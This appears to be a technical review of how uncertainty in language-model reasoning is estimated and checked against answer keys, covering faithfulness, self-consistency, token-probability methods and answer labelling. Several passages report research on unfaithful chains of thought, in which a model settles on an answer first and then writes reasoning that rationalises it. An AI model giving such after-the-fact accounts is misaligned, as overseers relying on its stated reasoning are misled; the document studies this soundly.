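# Validating uncertainty estimates for language model reasoning against the correctness of final answers

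## What is being estimated, and what can it be checked against?

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. It can answer a question with or without writing out its reasoning, and the prose tends to read equally smoothly whether or not the answer and reasoning are sound. Researchers in uncertainty quantification therefore try to give each output a score that indicates how far to trust it. They usually test these scores against an answer key, checking whether higher confidence goes with correct answers. This test is harder to interpret when the score concerns the reasoning, because the correctness of an answer doesn't establish whether the reasoning was good.

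### Chains of thought and other explanations

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure the uncertainty of a model's explanation as well as of its answer. It illustrates this with a problem in which Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The answer is 28.

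A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For the peach problem, it might read "Steven has 11 more than Jake, 17 + 11 = 28, so Steven has 28." *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term. Adding a few worked solutions to the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. When the reasoning came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. This is expected because the models write from left to right, so text that follows an answer cannot have helped produce it, though it might still accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

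An explanation is any text in which a model accounts for its answer. It can be a chain of thought, a justification written afterwards, or the other format that Tanneru and colleagues studied, in which the model scores each word of the question for importance. In their example for the peaches problem, the model gives 60% of the importance to "peaches", 20% each to "Jake" and "Steven", and none to 17 or 11. It answers 28 with a stated confidence of 100%, but it could not have got 28 from those three words alone.

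Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts whose final answer passes an automatic check. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, point out that checking only the final answer rewards lucky shortcuts as well as proper derivations.

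### Three properties of a response

Answer correctness is whether the final answer matches the right answer, whatever the reasoning. Step validity is whether each step is true and follows from what comes before it. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually led the model to its answer. The invented responses below show that a response can have some of these properties and lack others. The second column describes what we assume happened inside the model, which a reader of the text would not know.

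| Response | What led to the answer | Answer | Steps | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven has 11 more than Jake. 17 + 11 = 28. Steven has 28. | The addition | Right | Valid | Yes |
| Steven has 11 more than Jake. 17 + 11 = 28. Steven has 28. | The model had settled on 28 before writing | Right | Valid | No |
| Jake has 18. Steven has 11 more. 18 + 11 = 28. Steven has 28. | These steps, mistakes included | Right | Two errors that cancel | Yes |
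| Steven has 17 − 11 = 6. So Steven has 28. | Memory of a similar problem | Right | Invalid | No |
| Jake has 11 fewer, so subtract. 17 − 11 = 6. Steven has 6. | The subtraction | Wrong | Invalid | Yes |
| Jake has 11 fewer, so subtract. 17 − 11 = 6. Steven has 6. | The user had suggested 6 | Wrong | Invalid | No |

No row pairs a wrong answer with valid steps, because if every step is true and follows from the earlier ones, and the final answer repeats the last step, the answer has to be right. The exceptions are copying slips and errors in the answer key, and key errors are not negligible. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or unphysical. After corrections and exclusions, all 83 model solutions with a wrong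 answer contained a false step.

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that a chain with a wrong answer may be logically reliable. This can be true in the looser sense that the chain reasons correctly from a false premise, as when it misreads Jake's peaches as 16 and concludes that Steven has 27. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) defines a step as lacking groundedness if it conflicts with the question, and as lacking validity if it contains an error of inference or calculation. Step validity as defined above requires a step to have both properties.

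In the reverse case, a model reaches the right answer through bad steps. Mang and colleagues sorted examples of this from mathematics into six patterns. In one, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|. In another, an invalid step happens to give the right result, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. The fourth row of the table shows a "miracle step", their name for a jump to the correct result without a derivation. They suspect that models have often memorized the answer in such cases.

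The number of such cases found depends on the rules for counting them. One of the six patterns is dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first false claim in each solution, and did not mark a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete. Under that rule, they would probably accept the unchecked division.

Faithfulness is harder to observe than the other two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The first two rows of the table contain the same words, so they are equally plausible, and a reader can't tell them apart. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about chains that match the true solution at every step. To test faithfulness,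 an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by changing 17 to 20 in the model's own chain and checking whether the answer changes to 31. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as information flowing from the prompt through the chain to the answer. In the second row, the information goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

There is evidence that models can settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), simple probes could be used to predict a model's final answer from its activations before the chain of thought began, and pushing the activations along the direction the probes used changed the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a reasoning model's decision to call an external tool. Their intervention flipped the model's behaviour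 in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the new decision.

But models do not always decide on an answer before they reason. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of their reasoning on GSM8K problems and asked for the answer immediately. On problems they went on to solve, the models already had the right answer less than 5% of the time. I suspect that multi-step arithmetic leaves less room for an early decision than a choice about whether to use a tool, though not in every case.

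Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" in this literature most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to step validity. *GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. One of its unfaithful chains includes the invented claim that charging a laptop at 2% can damage its battery. The claim is false, but it may well be what led the model to its answer. A result about faithfulness in this sense therefore concerns whether the reasoning is sound, and gives no direct evidence about what went on inside the model.

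### Uncertainty about a question, and about one answer

Suppose a model attempts the peaches problem ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and answers 28 seven times and 6 three times. We can ask how likely the model is to solve this problem, or we can read a single response and ask whether its answer is right.

Li and colleagues write the uncertainty for a question x as U(x), before any particular reasoning has been seen. They write the uncertainty for a particular response as U(x, r), where r is the reasoning chain the model produced, including its answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) had made much the same distinction in *Generating with Confidence*, using "uncertainty" for the question and "confidence" for one response, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) follows them. Similarly, the variance of a bell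 curve describes the whole curve, while distance from the centre describes a single draw.

A common measure of U(x) is entropy, which grows as the answers spread out:

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x. Seven of the ten responses give the right answer and three give the wrong one, so the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.61. All ten responses get this same value, so it cannot be used to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues criticised earlier work for using U(x) to predict whether a particular response is correct, and found response-level confidence more reliable for that purpose.

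The two quantities need different checks. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to state a confidence both before and after reasoning, explains the difference by what the model has seen. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before reasoning, the confidence should estimate P(c = 1 | x), the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds. It can be checked against the success rate over many attempts, here 7/10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 if they are independent. The rate also depends on the model and the sampling settings, so it does not measure the problem's inherent difficulty.

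After reasoning, the confidence should estimate P(c = 1 | x, r, y), the chance that the model's answer y is right, and the check is whether y is correct. A confidence of 0.7 was right before the model began, but it poorly describes a response that has subtracted 11 from 17. Averaged over all the responses the model might give, the probability after reasoning equals the probability before it. A single label of 0 or 1 can't confirm a confidence of 0.7, so researchers pool many answers and measure calibration (whether stated confidence matches the share of right answers) or how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

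Estimating U(x, r) by holding the chain fixed and resampling the answer mostly measures how strongly the chain has committed the model to one answer. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, describes how the entropy of the answer can fall almost to zero once the chain has settled on a direction. A model that has written 17 − 11 = 6 will answer 6 nearly every time, even when 6 is the wrong answer to the problem.

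A model's stated confidence, by contrast, does vary with the chain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) held a question, solution and answer fixed, sampled 16 separate analyses of them, and recorded the confidence stated in each. Confidence varied noticeably less across these analyses than across different solutions to the same question. It therefore depends partly on the particular solution, as well as on the question and sampling noise. The comparison does not show whether the differences in confidence between solutions are accurate.

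A method's name is a poor guide to which uncertainty it estimates. Revalor and colleagues call their measure reasoning uncertainty, but they compute it as the average distance between several chains for one question. Every chain gets the same value, so the measure is a form of U(x) even though it is computed from reasoning chains. Tanneru and colleagues start from one original explanation and measure how well other explanations agree with it, so their score is specific to that explanation.

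### Why the answer key is not enough

Answer correctness is the easiest of the three properties to label. A program can often compare the answer with a reference, and people seldom disagree about the result. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists review 174 model solutions while two language models debated the full set of 237. On the solutions that both procedures covered, they agreed 95.6% of the time about whether the answer was right and 79.3% of the time about whether the reasoning contained any error. When both identified a first false step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

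Faithfulness has no comparable label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model's process would not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided gold labels, because an explanation can be faithful even when the process it describes led to a mistake.

Researchers therefore have good reason to fall back on the answer key, but whether it is a fair test depends on what the estimate is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues define U(x, r) as uncertainty about the final answer given the chain, so answer correctness is the right target. An explanation's uncertainty, however, is meant to describe the reasoning steps. For the response that reaches the correct answer despite stating that 18 + 11 = 28, a good estimate of answer correctness should be high, while a good estimate of step validity should be low. Checking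 against the answer key would count that low estimate as a mistake.

The difference between a right answer and valid reasoning may hardly matter on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which one model had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that only two had done so by coincidence. The difference matters a great deal on harder problems, such as the olympiad-level ones in Omni-MATH, for which Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for right answers with invalid chains.

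Answer correctness may be an even worse proxy for faithfulness. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), unfaithfulness at the answer step rose with the entropy of the answer for every model and dataset, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80, but had no consistent association with whether the answer was correct. An uncertainty estimate could therefore be informative about faithfulness and still look useless when scored against answer correctness.

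## How is uncertainty in a chain of reasoning turned into a number?

Researchers have to construct a number for a language model's confidence in a chain of thought, because the model doesn't store that confidence as a single figure. They can ask the model to state its confidence, have it attempt the question several times and compare the results, combine the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, or train a second program to estimate confidence from its internal states. The first two methods need little more than the model's text. The other two usually need its probabilities or weights, which companies often withhold. Many of the methods use the steps of a chain, but mostly to estimate whether the final answer is right.

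### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence is confidence that the model states in words or as a percentage. In the simplest version, the model answers the peaches problem, then a second prompt asks it to rate its answer from 0 to 10. A reply of 9 becomes a confidence of 0.9. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues used this version and three others in which the model writes its answer and confidence together. One prompt asks for a single number between 0 and 1. Another asks for the two best guesses with a probability for each, and the higher probability becomes the confidence. The last asks the model to divide a total of 1 among several candidate answers, so giving more to a wrong answer such as 6 leaves less for the correct answer, 28.

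A follow-up rating requires one short extra exchange. Asking for the confidence in the original prompt avoids that exchange but can change the reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 57.5% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. That fell to 51.5% when the prompt also asked for one confidence number, and to 44.9% when it asked for two guesses. For Qwen3-30B, asking for one number made almost no difference (54.8% without and 55.5% with). Comparing confidence scores from different prompts may therefore mean comparing scores for different answers.

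A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires access to the probabilities of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, added the steps of the chain, or only the most important ones, to the question, hoping to reduce the model's tendency to judge its own answers true.

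To score the steps as well as the answer, a prompt can ask the model for a percentage after each step, but these percentages then have to be combined. If the model gives 90% for each of three steps, the average and the minimum are both 90%, while the product is about 73%. If each percentage is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is valid. This can differ from the probability that the answer is right, because a model can reach the right answer through an invalid step.

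Researchers can also score the wording of a step without asking the reasoning model for a number. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rate how decisive each step sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. "Steven must have 28" would score high, and "maybe 28, but let me check" would score low. On short texts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. Gani and colleagues then compared the ratings with estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence.

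### Repeated sampling

Self-consistency began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that different correct chains lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. The share of responses that give the most common answer can therefore serve as a confidence score.

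In a different set of ten attempts at the peaches problem, seven might give 28, two might give 6, and one might give 187 by multiplying 17 by 11. The self-consistency is then 0.7 for a response with the answer 28, 0.2 for one with 6, and 0.1 for the one with 187.

These shares estimate the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, whatever chain r it happens to write:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

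The sum runs over all possible chains and can't be computed directly, but sampling some chains and counting their answers approximates it. The reasoning affects the score only through the answer it leads to, so a response that reaches 28 through two errors that cancel gets the same 0.7 as one that adds correctly. If the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts, the wrong answer would get 1.0.

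Counting works when a program can tell whether two answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. In free text, "28" and "Steven has 28 peaches" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for such cases. The method samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two responses belong in the same group if each entails the other, a test that *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also uses. "Steven has 28 peaches" entails "Steven has more than 20 peaches", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they go in separate groups. A separate model trained to recognise entailment judges each pair.

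The original method gives each group the total probability of its responses. If we instead weight the ten peach responses equally, the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). Suppose the seven correct responses used three wordings, with four, two and one responses each. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 1.47 nats, so the model would look much less certain just because it varied its phrasing.

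Entropy also depends on how the minority responses are split among answers. It is only 0.61 when all three wrong responses give the answer 6, although the self-consistency of 28 is 0.7 in both cases. Entropy describes the question, not a particular response.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups responses whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are close together, instead of running an entailment model on pairs of responses. For arithmetic, though, the result would depend on whether the embeddings of "Steven has 28" and "Steven has 26" are far apart.

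The main drawback of sampling is that the model has to write every chain in full. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but required 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. Confidence estimates often use only five or ten samples, but that still takes about five or ten times as many tokens as a single response.

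Sampling whole responses also gives little information about individual steps, because two chains may divide the work differently and a step in one often has no counterpart in the other. Gani and colleagues therefore keep the chain up to a given step and resample only what comes next. For each step, they sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and a judge decides whether each is consistent with the original step. The step's confidence is the share judged consistent. They score at most 20 steps per chain, always including the first and last, but scoring one response can still require generating 40,000 tokens. The method needs no probabilities, but the user must be able to make the model continue from a fixed piece of its own reasoning.

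This score measures how stable a step is, given the steps before it. If the model has already written "Jake has 11 fewer, so subtract," all ten continuations may say 17 − 11 = 6, which gives that step a confidence of 1.0. The mistake was the earlier decision to subtract, and only resampling that first step could show that the model was unsure about it.

### Token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Generating a single response therefore produces thousands of probabilities without extra computation. If the developer makes them available, researchers still have to choose how to combine them into one number.

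Multiplying the probabilities of the written tokens gives the probability of that exact text, which depends heavily on its length. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 200 tokens gets 0.13 and a chain of 2,000 gets about two in a billion. The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect and gives both chains 0.99, but it may also remove most of the differences between chains. When Wang and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by this mean, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, close to the 74.4% from an unweighted vote, because the weights were so similar. The probability of the answer tokens alone has a different weakness, since the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it.

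#### Looking for weak stretches

DeepConf, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, looks at the most likely candidates for each token. Its token confidence at position t is

C_t = −(1/k) Σ log P_t(j), for j = 1 to k

where P_t(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token. Take k = 3. If the top three candidates have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the token confidence is 3.08. If they have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.11. The formula looks backwards, but a very likely first candidate leaves little probability for the others, and their large negative logarithms push the score up. The result can rank chains, but a value of 3.08 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

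Averaging C_t over a whole chain can hide a stretch of low confidence. If a chain of 10,000 tokens has a token confidence of 8 for 1,000 consecutive tokens and 15 everywhere else, its average is still 14.3. DeepConf instead averages over overlapping windows, and uses either the lowest window or the mean of the lowest 10% of windows. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the lowest window in this example would average 8.2. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens, because reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long chain. An advantage of using the lowest window is that a program can monitor it as the model writes, and stop a chain that falls below a threshold.

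*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in a chain, which no longer have to be next to each other. It leaves out the rest on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic and don't help to tell good chains from bad ones.

Taking a minimum makes the score depend on length again, however, because a longer chain has more chances to dip. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. As single chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on competition problems, their lowest-window score fell by an average of 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same chains, it fell by only 0.15. The score fell further in the unshuffled chains because real confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a moving average doesn't smooth out slow drifts. After a correction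 for length, the score ranked right chains above wrong ones no better than chance. Preferring shorter chains worked at least as well as DeepConf. The test is worth repeating on the larger models that Fu and colleagues used.

Windows make no difference when a chain is shorter than one window, because the score is then the average over the whole chain. In Mallappa's data, 75% of the GSM8K chains that reached an answer were shorter than the 2,048-token window.

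#### Choosing the tokens that matter

Most of the tokens in "Steven has 11 more than Jake" reveal little about whether the model has understood the problem. CoT-UQ, Zhang and Zhang's method, has the model extract the key words from each step and rate their importance to the answer from 1 to 10. The confidence is a weighted average,

c = Σ tᵢpᵢ / Σ tᵢ

where tᵢ is a key word's importance and pᵢ its probability. Suppose the model picks "Jake" (importance 1, probability 0.99), "11 more" (9, 0.60) and "28" (10, 0.99). The confidence is 0.81, compared with 0.86 for an unweighted average, because the doubt falls on an important phrase.

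CoT-UQ takes a few extra prompts but no additional reasoning chains. Its weakness is that the importance ratings are themselves explanations by the model. In Tanneru and colleagues' example, the ratings gave no importance to either number, and ratings like these would direct CoT-UQ to the wrong words.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UQAC, which uses the model's attention weights to select tokens instead. These weights control how much information the model draws from each earlier token as it writes. UQAC starts at the answer and follows them backwards. From 28 they might lead to 17 and 11 in the previous line, and from there to "more" in the first step. Each round keeps up to three tokens with the highest combined weight, and the search continues until it finds no new tokens in the chain. Models tend to give high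 weights to the nearest tokens regardless of meaning, so UQAC reduces those weights first. It also uses only the 16 most sharply focused attention heads (parallel sets of weights).

The simplest UQAC score multiplies the probabilities of the traced tokens and the answer tokens. Because a long list of traced tokens pushes the product towards zero, a second version keeps at most ten, choosing those most similar to the answer tokens. A third version is meant to approximate the sum over all possible chains. It replaces one traced token at a time with each alternative that has a probability above 0.01, then adds up the probabilities of the resulting variants. This takes much less computing time than sampling new chains, because there are only about seven variants on average and a computer can process them in parallel. But the sum covers only small changes to the chain the model has already written,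 so it leaves out chains that set up the problem differently.

UQAC requires access to the model's attention weights as well as its probabilities, and its score applies to the answer. A high attention weight doesn't prove that a token determined the answer, so the traced tokens may not explain how the model reached it. Testing whether a token determined the answer would require intervening on that token.

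#### Counting disagreements between models

In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues tested whether UQAC's probabilities matter. They kept the tokens UQAC had selected but replaced their probabilities with a single constant for each model and dataset, so the product depended only on the number of tokens selected. In most of their comparisons, this product matched the observed accuracy better than the original score did, which suggests that much of UQAC's benefit comes from the number of tokens selected.

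They then looked for something more informative to count. In their method, Divergent Token Confidence (DTC), a second model reads the finished chain and assigns its own probabilities to the next token at every position. If P and Q are the two models' distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much they disagree:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here H is the entropy of a distribution. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that after "Steven has 11", one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "more" and 0.1 to "fewer", and the other assigns the reverse. The divergence is then 0.53, which is above the threshold of 0.50 for the Qwen2.5 models, so this position counts as a divergent token.

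If a chain has m divergent tokens, the simpler version of DTC sets the confidence to 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05 for ten or more. Three divergent tokens give 0.68. The other version raises the chain's mean token probability to the power m + 4, so chains with the same number of divergent tokens can get different confidences. For a mean probability of 0.95 and three divergent tokens, it gives 0.70.

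The second model can be small, and it only has to read the chain, which is much faster than writing one. If the first model's probabilities are unavailable, two outside models can read the chain instead, and DTC counts their disagreements. This assumes that disagreement between the outside models has roughly the same relation to accuracy as disagreement between the second model and the model that wrote the chain.

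A longer chain has more places where disagreement can occur, so length could affect this count too. Li and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-7B by dividing the count by the number of reasoning tokens. The count reflected more than length, because accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the group of chains with the lowest rate of disagreement to between 45% and 54% in the group with the highest.

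DTC counts divergent tokens at particular places in the chain, but the resulting number estimates uncertainty about the answer. A divergent token may mark an error or a correct step that the smaller model did not predict. Using the locations of these tokens to find invalid steps would require a separate test against labelled steps.

#### The shape of uncertainty along the chain

A count or an average discards the order in which uncertainty rises and falls. Two chains can both have an average token entropy of 0.5, even if one averages 0.9 in its early part, 0.4 in the middle and 0.2 in the late part, while the other averages 0.5 in all three. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) preserve this difference in what they call an uncertainty trace profile.

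One approach measures three kinds of uncertainty at each position in the chain. The first is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible tokens. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose, which is highest when p is 0.5. The third uses the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters to estimate how much p would change if they were slightly different. The approach computes each measure both for the next token and for the answer the model eventually gave. For the answer, it repeatedly cuts the chain short and measures the model's uncertainty about that answer given only the text before the cut.

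The result is six curves per chain. Grünefeld and colleagues summarise each curve with five numbers: its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A small classifier then learns from labelled answers how the resulting 30 numbers relate to correctness. In chains that led to correct answers, uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly.

The full profile requires the model's weights and a lot of compute, because the gradients take an extra backward pass through the model at every position. Most of the predictive power came from the next-token curves, which take less compute than the answer curves and were informative after only 300 tokens. Since the classifier learned from answer labels, its output estimates whether the answer is correct, even though its inputs describe the whole chain.

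### Predictors trained on hidden states

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer as it predicts the next token. They contain much more information than the final probabilities. To use them, researchers collect many responses, label the answers right or wrong, and train a small network to predict the label from the hidden states. SAPLMA is one of the earlier methods of this kind. Lookback Lens instead uses attention patterns to measure how much the model draws on the text it was given. The predictor adds only a few milliseconds per response, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

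Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChainUQ* that such predictors should treat the conclusion and the reasoning separately. In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answers a question in short numbered steps followed by a conclusion. ChainUQ then computes confidence in two stages.

The first stage is a network that reads the hidden states of the whole response, with the conclusion's tokens marked. It summarises the conclusion and the full response separately, compares the two summaries, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its training labels indicate only whether the final answer was right.

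In the second stage, a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, judges each step. A step passes if the context supports it and it leads logically towards the conclusion. This judge doesn't see the correct answer when it assesses the steps. A calibrator combines the share of steps that passed with other features, including the token probabilities and the distance between the hidden states of the reasoning and those of the conclusion. From these and the first score, it produces a second score. The final confidence is a mixture,

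ŝ = α · (second score) + (1 − α) · (first score)

followed by a last adjustment to match observed accuracy. ChainUQ learns a different α for each range of scores, so the judgements count for more where they have proved more useful.

The correction can be large. One question asked whether the band Dashboard Confessional has more members than World Party. The model correctly said yes, but the first stage gave this answer a confidence of 0.089. All four steps passed, and the confidence rose to 0.998. Another question asked whom a leader has the ability to guide. The model answered "leadership", and the first stage gave this 0.649. Two of the four steps failed, and the confidence fell to 0.096.

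Yu and colleagues trained the first stage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its AUROC there was 0.759, slightly above the 0.749 of SAPLMA, the best earlier method. (AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.) Across four datasets, the first stage improved on a predictor called UHead by an average of 3.1%.

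The second stage made a bigger difference on HotpotQA. A standard recalibration that used only the first score had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.020, compared with 0.011 for ChainUQ's calibrator. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.157 to 0.049.

This improvement warrants caution because, on HotpotQA, the same Mistral model judged the steps and decided whether the final answer matched the reference, so its errors could affect both the evidence and the label. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, a program checked the answers by exact matching, and the Brier score improved only from 0.111 to 0.109. However, StrategyQA had just 160 questions for fitting the calibrator, compared with 3,702 for HotpotQA, which could explain the difference. Yu and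 colleagues' ablations removed parts of the first-stage network, so they don't show how much the step judgements contributed.

The judge also requires substantial compute, since a model three times the size of the original has to process every new response. If it can assess the steps that well, its direct estimate of whether the final answer is correct would be a natural baseline.

ChainUQ's final number is still about the answer, because Yu and colleagues fit both stages to final-answer correctness, even though they motivate the method by saying that uncertainty estimates should go beyond it. A failed step lowers the confidence only to the extent that failed steps were associated with wrong answers in the data. The judge's verdicts are closer to a measure of step validity, so someone interested in the reasoning might do better to report them separately.

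Hidden states can also help to score individual steps. Gani and colleagues use a method called Recurrent Confidence Chain, which draws on them to work out how a step relates to the one before, and weights the step's token probabilities accordingly. This gives a local score qᵢ, which the method combines with the confidence so far:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

With δ = 0.5, local scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 become 0.9, 0.65 and 0.78. The third score drops because it includes doubt about the second step, which a purely local score leaves out.

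The choice of method can change which of two models appears more confident. Gani and colleagues applied Recurrent Confidence Chain, DeepConf and prefix-conditioned sampling to the same chains. On AIME problems, Recurrent Confidence Chain gave QwQ-32B an average confidence of 0.89 and a smaller DeepSeek model 0.76. DeepConf, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gave them 0.80 and 0.91 respectively.

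## How is an estimate scored against right and wrong answers?

To score an uncertainty estimate, researchers collect many responses, label each final answer right or wrong, and measure how well the confidence values match the labels. The measurement is simple arithmetic, but the labelling is less reliable because a program or a second language model usually does it, and any labelling mistakes affect the estimate's score.

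### Labelling the answers

Exact match, the strictest label, counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as the reference answer, usually after a program has removed trivial differences such as capitalization. This works well for whole numbers and multiple-choice letters, but most other answers can be written in several ways. *TinyV* (2025) lists right answers that programs can reject, such as "f(x)=2x" when the reference has "f(x) = 2 x", or an interval ending in ∞ instead of +∞.

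A checker for mathematical equivalence parses the model's answer and the reference answer and compares their values, so it can accept 56/2 for 28. Such checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested one on a DeepSeek model's answers to four sets of math problems, treating GPT-4o's judgments as correct. Nearly every answer the checker accepted was right, but it rejected 8% to 22% of the right answers, depending on the problem set.

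*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of answer checkers, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit in the review, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. In another, four checker configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same correct rewrites, so changing the settings can change which answers are labeled right.

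When answers are phrases or sentences, researchers often use word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the response gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as right if F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Here is how some responses to the peaches problem would fare if the reference answer were "28":

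| Response | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Right | Right (1.00) | Right |
| 28 peaches | Wrong | Right (0.67) | Right |
| Steven has 28 peaches | Wrong | Wrong (0.40) | Right |
| Either 6 or 28 | Wrong | Wrong (0.40) | Right |

F1 falls as the response gets longer, even when the extra words are harmless. Recall doesn't have this problem, but it is high even when a response hedges between two answers. F1 can also be high for a clearly wrong answer if the reference is a full sentence. For example, "Steven has 6 peaches" shares three of its four words with "Steven has 28 peaches", which gives an F1 of 0.75.

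Other word-overlap measures can fail on short answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that widely used code for ROUGE-2 returns zero whenever the response or the reference is shorter than two words, and that widely used code for BLEU does the same below four words. Most reference answers in the question sets they studied have only one or two words. Word overlap is still used, however. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) labelled answers to three question sets with ROUGE-L F1, but switched to another method in a setting where ROUGE-L proved unsuitable.

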